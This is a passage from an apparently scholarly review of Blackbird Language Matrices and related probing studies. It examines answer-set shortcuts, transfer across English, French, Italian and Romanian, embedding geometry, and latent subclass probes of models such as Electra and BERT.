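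Italian BLMs are also part of CALAMITA, a collection of Italian-language tests for language models, coordinated by the Italian Association for Computational Linguistics. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), Nissim, Croce and colleagues ran four open-weight models on CALAMITA's 22 challenges, which comprise 95 tasks. A journal version followed in June 2026. Merlo and colleagues cite the 2025 results and a first report on CALAMITA from 2024 as evidence that BLMs are hard for language models compared with other tasks.

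That difficulty may come from the Italian language rather than the logic of the puzzles. Nissim and colleagues note that less than 0.1% of the training examples for models such as Llama 2 are in Italian. The CALAMITA results also cover only four open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, which limits what they imply about newer and larger models.

Jiang and Merlo (2026) later examined how puzzle design affects learning. Merlo and colleagues report that, in this study, explicitly manipulating the analogies in a puzzle does not seem to help. They take this to suggest that models solve BLMs analytically, by identifying phrases and their properties, rather than by analogy between whole sentences.

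## Shortcuts that contrasting answers leave open

A contrasting answer set is supposed to make a solver find the structure under test, but it fails if the solver can find the right candidate some other way. Tests of agreement have had this problem before. In *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021) achieved high accuracy on French object–verb agreement with simple surface heuristics. The best-known case for multiple-choice puzzles comes from computer vision.

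### How RAVEN's candidates gave away the answer

RAVEN is a 2019 dataset of computer-generated versions of Raven's matrices, with eight candidate answers for each grid of shapes. The program that built the dataset made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its color or size.

Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle. Three wrong candidates have a different shape, two have a different size and two have a different color. Five of the eight candidates are then triangles, six are large and six are black. Someone who has never seen the grid can find the right answer by picking the most common value of each attribute.

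*Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu et al., 2021) described this flaw. Hu and colleagues trained models on the candidate answers alone, and they scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. A high score on RAVEN was therefore not evidence that a model had worked out the rules of the grid.

In their repair, the program starts with the right answer and makes a copy with one attribute changed, for example a large white triangle. It then copies both with a second attribute changed, giving four candidates, and copies all four with a third attribute changed, giving eight. Each changed attribute now has one value in four candidates and another in the other four, so the most common values no longer identify the right answer. On the repaired dataset, models that saw only the candidates scored close to chance.

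### A majority vote on the agreement puzzle

The wrong candidates in a BLM also come from altering the right answer. The table counts the values at each position over the eight candidates in the agreement template that Nastase and Merlo print. (The count is an independent analysis of the template, not one of their results.)

| Position | Plural | Singular | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 8 | 0 | 0 |
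| First attractor | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Second attractor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Verb | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The most common values are a plural subject, a plural first attractor, a singular second attractor and a plural verb. Only the right answer and the candidate with "and the experiment" have all four. Six candidates have "of" before the second attractor and only one has "and", so choosing the more common word gives the right answer, "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken".

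However, if the noun after "and" doesn't count as a second attractor, singular and plural are tied at three each. The majority vote then leaves two candidates, the right answer and "The computers with the programs of the experiments are broken".

The original answer set was less exposed to a majority shortcut. *BLM-AgrF* (An, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the French agreement puzzles with six candidates. In its printed example, three candidates have a singular subject and three a plural one, and the first attractor is split the same way. Choosing the majority value wherever there is one leaves three candidates. In Nastase and Merlo's later version, all the candidates have the right subject and most have the right first attractor.

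The candidate answers in the spray/load puzzles reveal more about which one is right. In the puzzle about the buyer, the tools and the bags, six of the nine candidates have "the buyer" as their subject, eight have an active verb, and five have "bags" directly after the verb. Four end in "with the tools", and no other ending occurs more than once. Combining these most common features gives "The buyer can load bags with the tools", which is the right answer.

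Hu and colleagues' repair would work for agreement with only two changes. The candidates with "and" and with a single attractor would make way for these two:

- The computers with the program of the experiments are broken.
- The computers with the program of the experiment is broken.

The eight candidates would then cover every combination of singular and plural for the two attractors and the verb, with four singulars and four plurals in each position. But the researchers could no longer tell whether a solver had miscounted the attractors or ignored how they were connected. Four candidates would also be ungrammatical instead of three. Error analysis works best when each wrong candidate differs from the right one in a single respect, but this also makes the majority value in each position a clue to the right answer.

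### One target for every puzzle

A solver could also learn what right answers look like and ignore the context. In the printed agreement template, the right answer always has the same chunk pattern. If every puzzle followed this template, the solver could learn to produce an embedding typical of that pattern, whatever the seven context sentences were. This possibility also comes from an independent analysis of the template, and the agreement data probably rule it out.

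An and colleagues varied the sequences to avoid "an overly consistent input". They made 24 sequences for each set of seed phrases and each of three clause types. Some start with a plural subject, so the eighth sentence has a singular one. Others put the sentences with two attractors first, so the eighth has only one attractor. The second attractor can also be plural. The pattern of right answers therefore varies across sequences, and the printed template shows only one variant.

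Nastase and Merlo built their version from these puzzles but do not say whether they kept the variation. Two facts suggest that they did. In its description of version 2.0 of the dataset, Idiap's *BLM-AgrF (Blackbird Language Matrices Subject-Verb agreement in French)* lists 2,048 training and 256 test puzzles of type I. The total is 2,304, which is exactly 32 sets of seed phrases times 24 sequences times three clause types. In addition, Merlo and colleagues report fourteen chunk patterns in the sentences they took from the contexts of the agreement puzzles in 2026, whereas the printed context contains only seven. (Two of the fourteen have no prepositional phrase, so they cannot come from the sequences that An and colleagues describe.)

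When the sequences vary, a solver can't rely on a single target, but it could still learn a short list of them. With 24 sequences and 2,000 training puzzles, it would see each sequence about 83 times, or somewhat fewer after the researchers set aside some puzzles for tuning. It could learn which answer goes with which sequence without working out that one number alternates on every line and another on every second line. If the researchers split the puzzles at random, the same sequences would recur in the test. Testing the solver on sequences kept out of training would show whether it had learned these rules or only the list.

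The spray/load puzzles are more vulnerable to shortcuts. Each of their two templates has one pattern for the right answer, and the solvers train on one template at a time, so a solver would only need to learn a single target.

*Blackbird Language Matrices Tasks for Generalization* (2023) contains a hint that this matters. In it, Merlo, Jiang and colleagues trained the feed-forward baseline on Electra embeddings with different amounts of data. The table gives F1 after training on type III puzzles, which have the most varied words. Guessing would score 0.167 on agreement, which still had six candidates, and 0.111 on spray/load.

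| Puzzles for training and tuning | Agreement | Spray/load, first template | Spray/load, second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.332 | 0.795 | 0.731 |
| 200 | 0.402 | 0.814 | 0.848 |
| 500 | 0.468 | 0.882 | 0.876 |
| 2,000 | 0.741 | 0.938 | 0.903 |

Given fifty puzzles to learn from, a fifth of them set aside for tuning, the solver answered more than 70% of spray/load puzzles correctly but only a third of agreement puzzles. The 2023 study attributes the high spray/load score from so few puzzles to a strong signal of the alternation in the embeddings. A fixed target would also explain the score, because the solver would only have to learn what one kind of sentence looks like. Both explanations could be true, since a strong signal would make the target easier to learn.

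### What a shortcut would undermine

If a solver took either shortcut, its score would not show whether it had used the sequence. This would most undermine Merlo and colleagues' claim that solvers detect systematic regularities across sentences, which they base partly on the two-level solver's success. A solver with a fixed target detects no such regularities, even if it gets every puzzle right.

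The shortcut would also suggest another explanation for the solvers' mistakes on agreement, which Merlo and colleagues attribute to the logic of the sequence. A solver with a fixed target could make the same mistakes, mostly choosing candidates with a wrong attractor, if an attractor's number were less prominent in the embedding than a clash between subject and verb. Electra might well represent sentences this way, since it is trained to detect words that don't belong. The mistakes would then reflect what the embeddings emphasize, and the solver would not have used the sequence at all.

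A solver that took a majority vote would probably make different mistakes. Three of the eight agreement candidates have a singular verb and two have a singular first attractor, so a solver using only the vote should choose the candidate with just the verb wrong more often than the one with just the first attractor wrong. The tested solvers do the opposite, which is some evidence against this shortcut, although positions may not carry equal weight in the embeddings.

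A solver that uses either shortcut still provides evidence that chunk patterns can be told apart. If it looks for a plural subject with a plural first attractor and a singular second one, it still has to recognize that combination in test sentences and distinguish it from close alternatives. With type III puzzles, it has to do this across sentences that share few words. The embeddings must therefore contain enough information to separate the right pattern from the wrong ones, but not necessarily enough to separate all fourteen.

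The experiment on single sentences supports the broader claim and is much less open to these shortcuts. Any of the fourteen patterns can be the right one, so always choosing the same pattern would not work. The wrong candidates are chosen at random instead of being altered copies of the right answer, so going with the majority should not favor the right answer. The candidates could still leak the answer if the program drew the wrong ones from a pool in which some patterns had fewer sentences. Those patterns would rarely appear as wrong candidates, so a solver could guess that a candidate with a rare pattern was right. Drawing every pattern equally often would prevent this.

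### Making the context matter

The BLM solvers predict an embedding before they compare the candidates, so they cannot count how many candidates have a plural verb, which would be the simplest form of majority voting. A network that receives all the candidates at once could do this, as could a generative model given them in a prompt.

In the puzzles on tense and agreement that Merlo and colleagues gave ChatGPT, following the majority of candidates happens to give the wrong answer. Only two of the six candidates in the printed example contain a parenthetical phrase such as "regardless of the circumstances", and the right answer is one of them. A model that followed the majority would choose a candidate that lacks the phrase but is otherwise correct.

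Predicting first doesn't stop a solver from using a fixed target, because it can produce the same kind of embedding every time. Varying the words doesn't prevent this either, although it makes both shortcuts harder. In type I, where the same words recur, a solver can take a majority vote just by matching words, and it can copy the vocabulary of its prediction from the context. In type III, it has to recognize grammatical features across different vocabularies. Merlo and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 study that minimal variation in training may provide "shallow indicators" that confuse a system.

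A better safeguard is to pair the same answer set with contexts that require different answers. The English change-of-state and object-drop puzzles nearly do this. They share the same eight types of candidate answer, and their contexts have the same structure up to the seventh sentence. Only that sentence shows whether the subject undergoes the action or performs it, which determines the right answer.

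The majority doesn't help here either. Four of the eight candidates in the puzzle about the witch have "an oath" as their subject, and the other four have "the witch". Six have an active verb, but "by chance", "by the witch" and "by an oath" each occur twice. A solver that relied on the majority would still have four candidates left and no way to choose the right subject.

But shared answer sets help only if one solver has to handle both kinds of puzzle. A solver trained on change-of-state verbs alone could always aim for a subject that undergoes the action. Nastase, Samo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Italian sentence embeddings properties through multi-tasking*, trained a system on several Italian puzzles together, including these two. The puzzles shared a sentence level, but each kind had its own task level, which could still learn its own fixed target.

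Even a fully shared solver might not need the context, because the verb appears in every candidate. If the solver learned that "break" goes with one kind of answer and "paint" with the other, it could choose correctly from the verb alone. Nastase and colleagues split these puzzles by verb, which stops a solver from memorizing individual verbs. But the solver could still recognize a new verb's class if the embeddings already separate the two classes, and Nastase and Merlo cite work in which Electra detected verb classes well. The Italian candidates may offer another clue, since Merlo and colleagues note that these candidates keep the morphology of the correct alternation, such as the reflexive-like "si".

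Agreement allows a stricter version, in which the candidates are identical down to the last word. Four of the eight candidates could each be the right answer to a different sequence:

| Right answer | What the context would show |
|---|---|
| The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken. | The printed sequence |
| The computers with the programs of the experiments are broken. | The same sequence with a plural second attractor |
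| The computers with the program of the experiment are broken. | The first attractor starts with the plural |
| The computers with the programs are broken. | Sentences with two attractors come first |

If every answer set appeared with all four contexts, a solver that ignored the context would give the same answer each time, so it could be right in at most a quarter of cases. This limit would apply to any shortcut based only on the candidates, including unnoticed ones. The wrong candidates could also stay as close to the right answer as error analysis requires.

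### Controls for choice tasks

The remaining way to find a shortcut is to remove the information a solver is supposed to use and see whether its score falls. Three controls would do this for BLMs, but Nastase and Merlo report none of them, and neither do Merlo and colleagues in the main text of their 2026 paper.

The first control removes the context. For the existing solvers, a researcher would replace the seven context embeddings with the same fixed vectors in every puzzle and train the solver from scratch. The solver could then learn only one target for all puzzles, and its score would measure how well that target performs. This control would miss the majority shortcut, because these solvers never compare the candidates. To detect that shortcut, the researcher would train a second network on the complete answer sets alone, as Hu and colleagues did with RAVEN.

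The score without context is a better baseline than chance. A solver that rejects ungrammatical sentences can eliminate three of the eight agreement candidates and guess among the other five, which raises its expected accuracy from 12.5% to 20%. Claims about the sequence should therefore be judged against a baseline of at least 20%. If the solver reached 60% without the context and 90% with it, only the 30-point difference could count as evidence that it used the context.

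The second control shuffles the order of the seven sentences, differently in each puzzle. Its result needs careful interpretation because the agreement puzzle can be solved without the order. In the printed version, the context shows all four combinations of singular and plural for a subject and one attractor. With a singular second attractor added, it shows only three of the four. The missing combination, a plural subject and a plural first attractor, is the right answer. A solver could find it by checking which combination is missing, without using the order of the sentences.

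If scores stayed high after shuffling the context sentences, the solver might still be using the context, but it would not need alternation or progression to do so. A drop in scores would be easier to interpret if the researcher retrained the solver on shuffled puzzles, since one trained on ordered puzzles might fail just because the input is unfamiliar. Comparing shuffled contexts with no context would then help distinguish the benefit of having the sentences from the benefit of their order.

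The third control adapts the random labels that Hewitt and Liang used for probes. In the single-sentence experiment, a researcher could pair the fourteen chunk patterns at random. For example, a singular subject with no prepositional phrase might be paired with a plural subject followed by two singular prepositional phrases. The correct candidate would then have the pattern paired with the input's, and no grammatical rule would connect the two patterns.

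If a solver did almost as well on these arbitrary pairs as on the real task, that would show it can learn any association between patterns it can tell apart. Its success on the real task would still be evidence that the embeddings distinguish the patterns, but not that sentences with the same pattern have similar embeddings before the solver transforms them.

To measure how much the solver memorizes about words, which random pairs of patterns don't measure, the researcher could sort the subject nouns into arbitrary groups. For example, "computer" might belong with "key" but not with "vase". The right candidate would be the one whose subject comes from the same group as the input's subject. Because the same phrases recur in training and test, a solver could succeed by memorizing the groups, whereas random labels for whole sentences cannot carry over to new sentences.

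## Whether the recovered structure is general or superficial

Even a solver that doesn't exploit shortcuts in the answer set has to recognize plural subjects and prepositional phrases from Electra's embeddings. The embeddings might represent a plural subject the same way regardless of wording, language or task. Or they might only preserve traces of particular forms, such as the French article "les" or the English ending "-s", which the solver learns to combine into a chunk pattern. In both cases, the solver would score high on new sentences of the same kind.

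The two possibilities lead to different predictions about transfer, which is how well a solver trained on one dataset does on another. If the representation is general, a solver trained on English should recognize the same patterns in French. Training on several languages together should help, or at least do no harm, and what the solver learns about sentences from one puzzle should help with another. If the solver relies on particular forms, transfer should fail where the forms differ and partly succeed where they are similar.

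Transfer could also fail for another reason. A model could represent plural subjects in English and in French independently of the wording, but along different directions in the embedding space. A solver trained on English would then fail on French even though neither representation was superficial. Successful transfer is therefore good evidence of a shared representation, but failed transfer is harder to interpret.

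### From one language to another

*Exploring syntactic information in sentence embeddings through multilingual subject-verb agreement* (Nastase, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests transfer between English, French, Italian and Romanian. These languages build the sentences in much the same way but mark number differently. In English, only the noun changes between "the owner" and "the owners". In French ("le propriétaire", "les propriétaires") and Italian ("il padrone", "i padroni"), the article changes too. Romanian attaches the article to the noun, as in "posesorul" and "posesorii".

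The researchers built single-sentence questions in each language, as in the first experiment, and trained the same solver on one language at a time, then on all four together. They tested each version on all four languages. The table gives F1 scores, with chance at 0.125.

| Trained on | English test | French test | Italian test | Romanian test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.160 | 0.141 | 0.144 |
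| French | 0.207 | 0.978 | 0.206 | 0.150 |
| Italian | 0.179 | 0.372 | 0.982 | 0.161 |
| Romanian | 0.164 | 0.197 | 0.192 | 0.673 |
| All four | 0.780 | 0.865 | 0.811 | 0.432 |

Transfer between languages almost fails. Even in the best case, from Italian to French, the solver gets more than 60% of the questions wrong. Training on all four languages also gives lower scores than training on the test language alone.

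Transfer results were similar on the agreement puzzles. After training on type I puzzles, the two-level solver scored 0.466 from Italian to French and 0.341 from French to Italian, but no more than 0.188 between any other two languages. Joint training reduced performance less on these puzzles. F1 fell from 0.884 to 0.839 in English and from 0.948 to 0.938 in French, and rose from 0.845 to 0.868 in Italian. The only large drop was in Romanian, from 0.733 to 0.462.

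Nastase and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do not encode abstract syntactic structure, and that the probe or task assembles it "upon request" from clues specific to each language. The only real transfer they found was between French and Italian, which mark phrases and number in similar ways. They also plotted the latent vectors after joint training and found a separate set of pattern clusters for each language.

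The plot is weaker evidence than the scores. One latent number that encoded the language could separate the clusters even if the other four represented the patterns identically in every language. Such a difference might also explain some of the failed transfer. If every French embedding differed from its English counterpart by the same fixed amount, a solver trained on English would receive unfamiliar inputs in French, even if a plural subject changed the embeddings of both languages in the same way. Subtracting each language's average embedding before training would remove this offset.

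### An English model with high scores in French

The choice of model causes a more serious problem. Nastase and colleagues describe their Electra as multilingual, but the version they name is Google's original base model. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, write that they pre-trained only on English data, and they mention multilingual training only as a future possibility. A model trained on English had little opportunity to learn French or Italian grammar, let alone a representation common to both, so the experiment can't show whether multilingual models share grammar across languages.

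The solver scored 0.978 within French and 0.982 within Italian, slightly higher than within English, using embeddings from a model that had presumably seen only stray fragments of either language. The solver can therefore score almost perfectly even when the model hasn't learned the language's grammar, provided that the embeddings preserve visible differences such as the one between "le" and "les". The solver may have done worst in Romanian because Romanian puts more of this information into endings, which the model's tokenizer may or may not separate from the noun.

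The low Romanian score doesn't mean the information was missing from the model's output. Merlo and colleagues' later experiment with averaged token vectors reached 0.896 in Romanian, on somewhat different sentences.

The superficial explanation is likely for French, Italian and Romanian, but mainly because of how Electra was trained. The question remains open for English. Evidence from truly multilingual models is mixed. Nastase and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mueller and colleagues as evidence that multilingual BERT does not share agreement information between languages, and a 2023 study by de Varda and Marelli that found neurons encoding number agreement across languages. Repeating the transfer experiment with multilingual BERT would be straightforward, since the same solver already finds chunk patterns in that model's embeddings.

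The puzzles now also cover more varied languages. Merlo and colleagues list Turkish and Hebrew among the languages of their change-of-state puzzles. In their 2026 paper, they conclude that large language models' representations contain the phrases and properties needed for the puzzles, but they still maintain that the models "do not generalise nor abstract well or systematically".

### One sentence level for three puzzles

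General structure should also be useful for more than one task. Agreement puzzles and verb puzzles both require finding the phrases in a sentence, but agreement puzzles then depend on the phrases' grammatical number and verb puzzles on their semantic roles. In the Italian study introduced earlier, Nastase and colleagues compared training a separate solver for each of three kinds of puzzle with training on all three jointly, using a shared sentence level.

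They used embeddings from an Electra model trained on Italian and from the same Google model as in the multilingual study, which they again call multilingual. The table gives F1 scores for training and testing on type I.

| Embeddings | Training | Agreement | Change-of-state verbs | Object-drop verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian Electra | Separate | 0.909 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Italian Electra | Joint | 0.772 | 0.910 | 0.996 |
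| Google's Electra | Separate | 0.875 | 0.599 | 0.749 |
| Google's Electra | Joint | 0.664 | 0.543 | 0.714 |

Joint training reduced performance on agreement the most. With the Italian embeddings, the solver more often chose candidates in which an attractor had the wrong number. Nastase and colleagues infer that number and semantic roles compete when the solver extracts them, and that abstract notions such as constituents do not seem to be present in the embeddings.

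They had expected joint training to do at least as well as separate training because it used the union of the training sets. But their result tables show that the joint solver had less than half as many examples of each kind of puzzle. It was trained on 1,000 of each, while the separate solvers had 2,052 agreement puzzles of type I, 3,000 each of types II and III, and 2,160 puzzles for each kind of verb. Agreement was also the task where the feed-forward baseline of 2023 gained most from additional data, so some of the loss on agreement here may be due to the smaller training sets rather than to sharing. The right comparison would be with separate solvers trained on 1,000 puzzles.

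The width of the latent vector is another possible cause. Its five noisy values now have to encode grammatical number for one puzzle and roles for the others, which could exceed their capacity even if the embedding represented phrases in a fully general way. Testing a wider latent vector would show whether the puzzles compete in the embedding or only in the solver. Joint training also did not always lower scores. With Google's embeddings and type II training, it improved the change-of-state scores on all three test types, for example from 0.486 to 0.536 on type II.

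Comparing the two models may be more informative about generality than comparing the two kinds of training. On change-of-state verbs, separate solvers scored 0.919 with the Italian model and 0.599 with the English one. On agreement the scores were closer, at 0.909 with the Italian model and 0.875 with the English one, and when the researchers trained and tested on type II, the English model scored higher, at 0.881 against 0.784. Using a model trained on Italian thus seems to help a great deal with identifying which participant can be the subject of a verb, but little or not at all with agreement. This would be expected if solvers got number from visible articles and endings but needed the model's information about Italian verbs to get the roles. The two models probably differ in more than their language, so this uncontrolled comparison is only suggestive.

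### Where in the embedding the patterns lie

If a solver assembles chunk patterns from separate clues, it might be possible to find where those clues are in the embedding. In *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, Nastase and Merlo (2024) removed most of the solver's connections so that they could trace each latent number back to parts of the embedding.

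They first moved the 15-by-15 kernels in steps of 15 instead of one, which divides the 32-by-24 table into six areas that don't overlap. Two are 15 rows by 15 columns, two are 15 by 9, and two are strips from the bottom two rows, 15 and 9 columns wide. With 40 kernels, this gives 240 outputs.

In the ordinary solver, every output feeds all five latent numbers. Nastase and Merlo multiplied these connections by a mask:

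W_m = W × softmax(M/τ).

W contains the connection weights and M contains learned scores for them. Softmax turns an output's five scores into positive shares that add up to 1. When the temperature τ is low, nearly all of that total goes to one latent number, so each latent number ends up with its own set of outputs.

F1 fell only from 0.997 to 0.977, or from about 2 mistakes to 18 on 798 questions. Scores also vary more than this between studies. With the same kind of Electra vector and English questions of the same design, the ordinary solver scored 0.997 in Nastase and Merlo's first experiment, 0.975 in the multilingual study and 0.955 in the 2025 study.

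To locate the information, Nastase and Merlo compared the values of each output across patterns. They discarded 83 of the 240 outputs because their values did not differ significantly between patterns. For the rest, they compared pairs of patterns that differed only in the grammatical number of one phrase, in how many phrases there were, or in the grammatical number of the subject and verb together. The largest differences appeared in a few combinations of kernel and area, mostly near the bottom of the table. Much of the chunk information seemed to lie in the last two rows, which contain 48 of the 768 numbers.

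Nastase and Merlo conclude that specific regions of the embedding encode chunk information. But the grid could make the bottom rows stand out. An output from a bottom strip combines 30 or 18 numbers, while one from a larger area combines 225 or 135. Even if the informative numbers were spread evenly over the embedding, a few of them would be easier to detect among 18 than among 225.

Shuffling the embedding's numbers before reshaping, the test suggested earlier for periodicity, would also separate these two explanations. If particular numbers carry the information, it should move with them to other parts of the grid, but if the bottom strips still stand out, the grid is the cause. Training one solver on the 48 numbers alone and another on the remaining 720 would be a more direct check. Even a clear result would apply only to this copy of Electra, since retraining the model from a different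 starting point would probably arrange the numbers differently.

### Perpendicular vectors with the same information

Comparing the embeddings directly would be much simpler than tracing information through a solver, but it relies on the assumption that close vectors encode similar things. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested this assumption by representing the same sentence in three ways: as the average of its token vectors, as the vector of the first, artificial token, and as the vector of a randomly chosen token.

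They measured the cosine similarity between the three representations for web sentences in six languages. They then tested each representation on FlashHolmes, a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks that uses linear probes. Finally, they trained the chunk solver on one representation and tested it on the others. The table compares averaged and first-token vectors. The FlashHolmes scores are averages over its semantic tasks, and the last column gives F1 for a solver trained on averaged vectors and tested on first-token vectors.

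| Model | How close the two vectors are | FlashHolmes, averaged | FlashHolmes, first token | Chunk patterns across the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Quite dissimilar | 0.463 | 0.449 | 1.000 |
| RoBERTa | Close | 0.468 | 0.386 | 0.943 |
| DeBERTa | Almost perpendicular | 0.436 | 0.373 | 0.174 |
| Electra | Almost perpendicular | 0.474 | 0.460 | 0.999 |

How close two vectors are does not predict how similarly they perform. RoBERTa's two vectors are close together, yet their scores differ more than those of any other model in the table. Electra's two vectors are almost perpendicular but score nearly the same. The random token's vector is close to the average in all four models, but with Electra it scores only 0.409 on the semantic tasks.

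Nastase and Merlo say that DeBERTa's two vectors also perform similarly, including on syntactic structure, but their results hardly support this. The two differ by 0.063 on the semantic tasks, and the solver mostly fails to find chunk patterns in either.

A simple example makes the result for Electra less puzzling. Suppose embeddings had three numbers, and an averaged vector were (10, 0, p) and a first-token vector (0, 10, p), where p is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. For a plural sentence, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/101, or about 0.01, so they are almost perpendicular. A solver that uses only the third number would still transfer perfectly from one to the other. The averaged vectors of a plural and a singular sentence have a similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, although they differ in the property of interest. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest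 numbers, and the ones that encode the property may be small.

Nastase and Merlo draw a stronger conclusion, that linguistic features lie in weighted combinations of dimensions. They reason that cosine similarity treats every dimension the same and misses what the embeddings share, whereas a trained network finds it because it can weight and combine dimensions. Their results do show that the network finds structure that cosine similarity misses. It is plausible that this structure lies in combinations of dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis supports that view, but the example shows that cosine similarity would also miss a feature stored in a single small number. Telling the two cases apart would require checking whether any individual dimension predicts the pattern.

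### How much the solver contributes

Similarity between raw embeddings therefore cannot replace a trained solver. The solver chooses among the candidates by cosine similarity, but it compares their embeddings with a vector it predicts. Through training, it in effect learns which dimensions to weight. In the three-number example, it could predict (0, 0, 1), which has a positive similarity with every plural sentence and a negative one with every singular sentence.

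But a solver that can do this may also create structure that the embeddings lack. A researcher can estimate the solver's contribution with two baselines. The first uses no training and chooses the candidate whose raw embedding is closest to the input's, which shows how much of the score requires a solver. The second, also used with probes, trains the same solver on embeddings from an Electra with random weights.

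Transfer may also fail because of the solver. In the 2025 results, the solver worked on vectors almost perpendicular to those it was trained on, so it is not simply brittle. But the new vectors represented English sentences built from the same list of phrases, so a solver that had learned to recognize individual words or endings could also have transferred.

Each solver in the language experiment was trained on 2,576 questions built from one list of phrases. In French, "les" always indicates a plural, so a solver that relies on it makes no mistakes, and training does not push it toward a more general feature, even if the embedding contains one. Training on three languages and testing on the fourth would make cues from a single language less useful. Researchers could also count how many French examples a solver trained on Italian needs to reach a given score, compared with a new solver. If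 the Italian solver needs far fewer, the languages share something that did not show up when it was tested on French immediately.

Because the model has learned English, a test could use English alone. A solver would train only on prepositional phrases with regular plurals, such as "with the programs", and then choose between "with the mouse" and "with the mice". The verb would not help it choose, because the verb agrees with the subject and not with these nouns. Success would mean that the solver had found plural number in the embedding apart from the ending "-s". Failure would suggest that it had learned the ending.

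## Coarse labels and consistency constraints in place of answer sets

The answer sets for chunk patterns specify the boundaries between the patterns, so a solver may create distinctions that Electra's embeddings barely contain. Less specific supervision should make this harder. If a probe is trained without those boundaries and still produces familiar categories, the categories are more likely to come from the embeddings.

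Two designs give the probe less supervision than answer sets do. Latent subclass learning gives the probe a yes-or-no label and lets it divide the "yes" cases into classes of its own. Contrast-consistent search gives it no labels, only a rule that its outputs for a statement and that statement's negation must satisfy.

### A yes-or-no label over 32 hidden classes

*Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) introduced latent subclass learning, a way to find which categories a language model's vectors contain without specifying those categories to the probe in advance. In one task, the probe classifies noun phrases by whether they name an entity. People, dates and organizations are all labeled "yes", so the training labels don't distinguish between them.

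An ordinary yes-or-no probe computes one score. This one computes a score sᵢ = Wᵢx for each of N hidden classes, where x is the vector for the phrase and W is a table of learned weights. The probability of "yes" is

P(yes | x) = Σ exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(sᵢ)).

Suppose there are three hidden classes, and the probe gives "Pierre Vinken" scores of 2, 0 and −1 for them. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 8.76, so the probability of "yes" is 8.76/(8.76 + 1), or 0.90. The class with the score of 2 contributes 84% of the sum, so the probe assigns the phrase to that class. For real entities, training rewards only a high sum, regardless of which class contributes most to it.

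The probe could therefore put every entity in the same class and still answer perfectly. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two terms to the loss:

α [log N − H(average of C(x))] + β [average of H(C(x))].

C(x) is the distribution of one phrase over the hidden classes, and H is entropy. The α term is small when the phrases in a batch together use all the classes evenly, and the β term is small when each phrase belongs clearly to one class. When α = β, minimizing the sum of the two terms maximizes the information that the classes carry about the inputs.

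Michael and colleagues compared the hidden classes with human annotation using a measure called B-cubed. For each phrase, precision is the share of phrases in its hidden class that have its human label, and recall is the share of phrases with its human label that are in its hidden class. B-cubed averages each over all phrases and combines the two averages into F1. The researchers also calculated an effective number of classes, which is lower than the actual number when some classes are nearly empty. The table shows how the added terms affected the entity task with BERT-large, a 24-layer version of BERT.

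| Training | Effective number of classes | Classes an average phrase is spread over | Yes-or-no accuracy | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 2.85 | 1.45 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| α term only | 4.78 | 31.23 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| β term only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Both terms | 7.00 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Direct probe with human labels | 8.58 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With the α term alone, the probe spread each phrase over nearly all 32 classes. With the β term alone, it put every phrase in one class. With both terms, it produced distinct classes, but yes-or-no accuracy fell by eight percentage points.

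The human labels did influence one part of the method, the strengths of the added terms, which Michael and colleagues chose by comparing F1 against those labels on two tasks. Choosing them this way gives the probe far less information than training on the labels would, but it favors settings that reproduce the annotators' categories.

### People, dates and small numbers

The experiments tested ELMo and BERT-large, with BERT's context-free word vectors as a baseline. The tasks were to recognize named entities, syntactic phrases, pairs of words with a direct grammatical dependency, and pairs of a verb and one of its arguments. The "no" cases were other noun phrases for the named-entity task, arbitrary stretches of text for the phrase task, and unconnected pairs for the two pair tasks. Each cell for a model gives F1, with the effective number of classes in brackets.

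| Task | Effective number of human categories | Context-free vectors | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 9.71 | 0.26 (4.33) | 0.50 (5.07) | 0.50 (7.50) |
| Syntactic phrases | 7.15 | 0.34 (1.47) | 0.30 (10.16) | 0.35 (7.80) |
| Dependencies | 22.91 | 0.11 (1.33) | 0.29 (11.11) | 0.19 (11.22) |
| Semantic roles | 8.73 | 0.26 (2.81) | 0.24 (22.35) | 0.24 (18.70) |

Overall F1 is a poor guide here, because a probe that groups nearly everything together gets high recall. This is why the context-free vectors match or beat ELMo's F1 on phrases and roles. Michael and colleagues therefore also measured how often two human labels share a hidden class compared with chance. On that measure, the classes from context-free vectors contained almost no information about the human categories.

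The clearest discovery was a class for people in ELMo, with an F1 of 0.81 on the human label "person". BERT scored 0.48 because it grouped people with places and nationalities, but it did better on dates, at 0.70 against ELMo's 0.38. Neither model separated events, laws or languages, which all scored 0.03 or less.

ELMo and BERT also group numbers differently from the annotation scheme, which separates cardinals such as "three" from ordinals such as "third". Both models put small cardinals, up to about seven, together with ordinals and apart from larger numbers. A direct probe using the annotators' labels would have had no category for this grouping.

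For semantic roles, the hidden classes were finer than the human labels. These labels come from PropBank, which numbers the main participants of each verb. ARG0 is usually the agent and ARG1 the theme. In BERT, ARG0 had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.17, while ARG1 had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.09. The probe thus split each label across many classes, several of which consisted largely of that label. Michael and colleagues find this reasonable because PropBank's core roles mean different things for different verbs.

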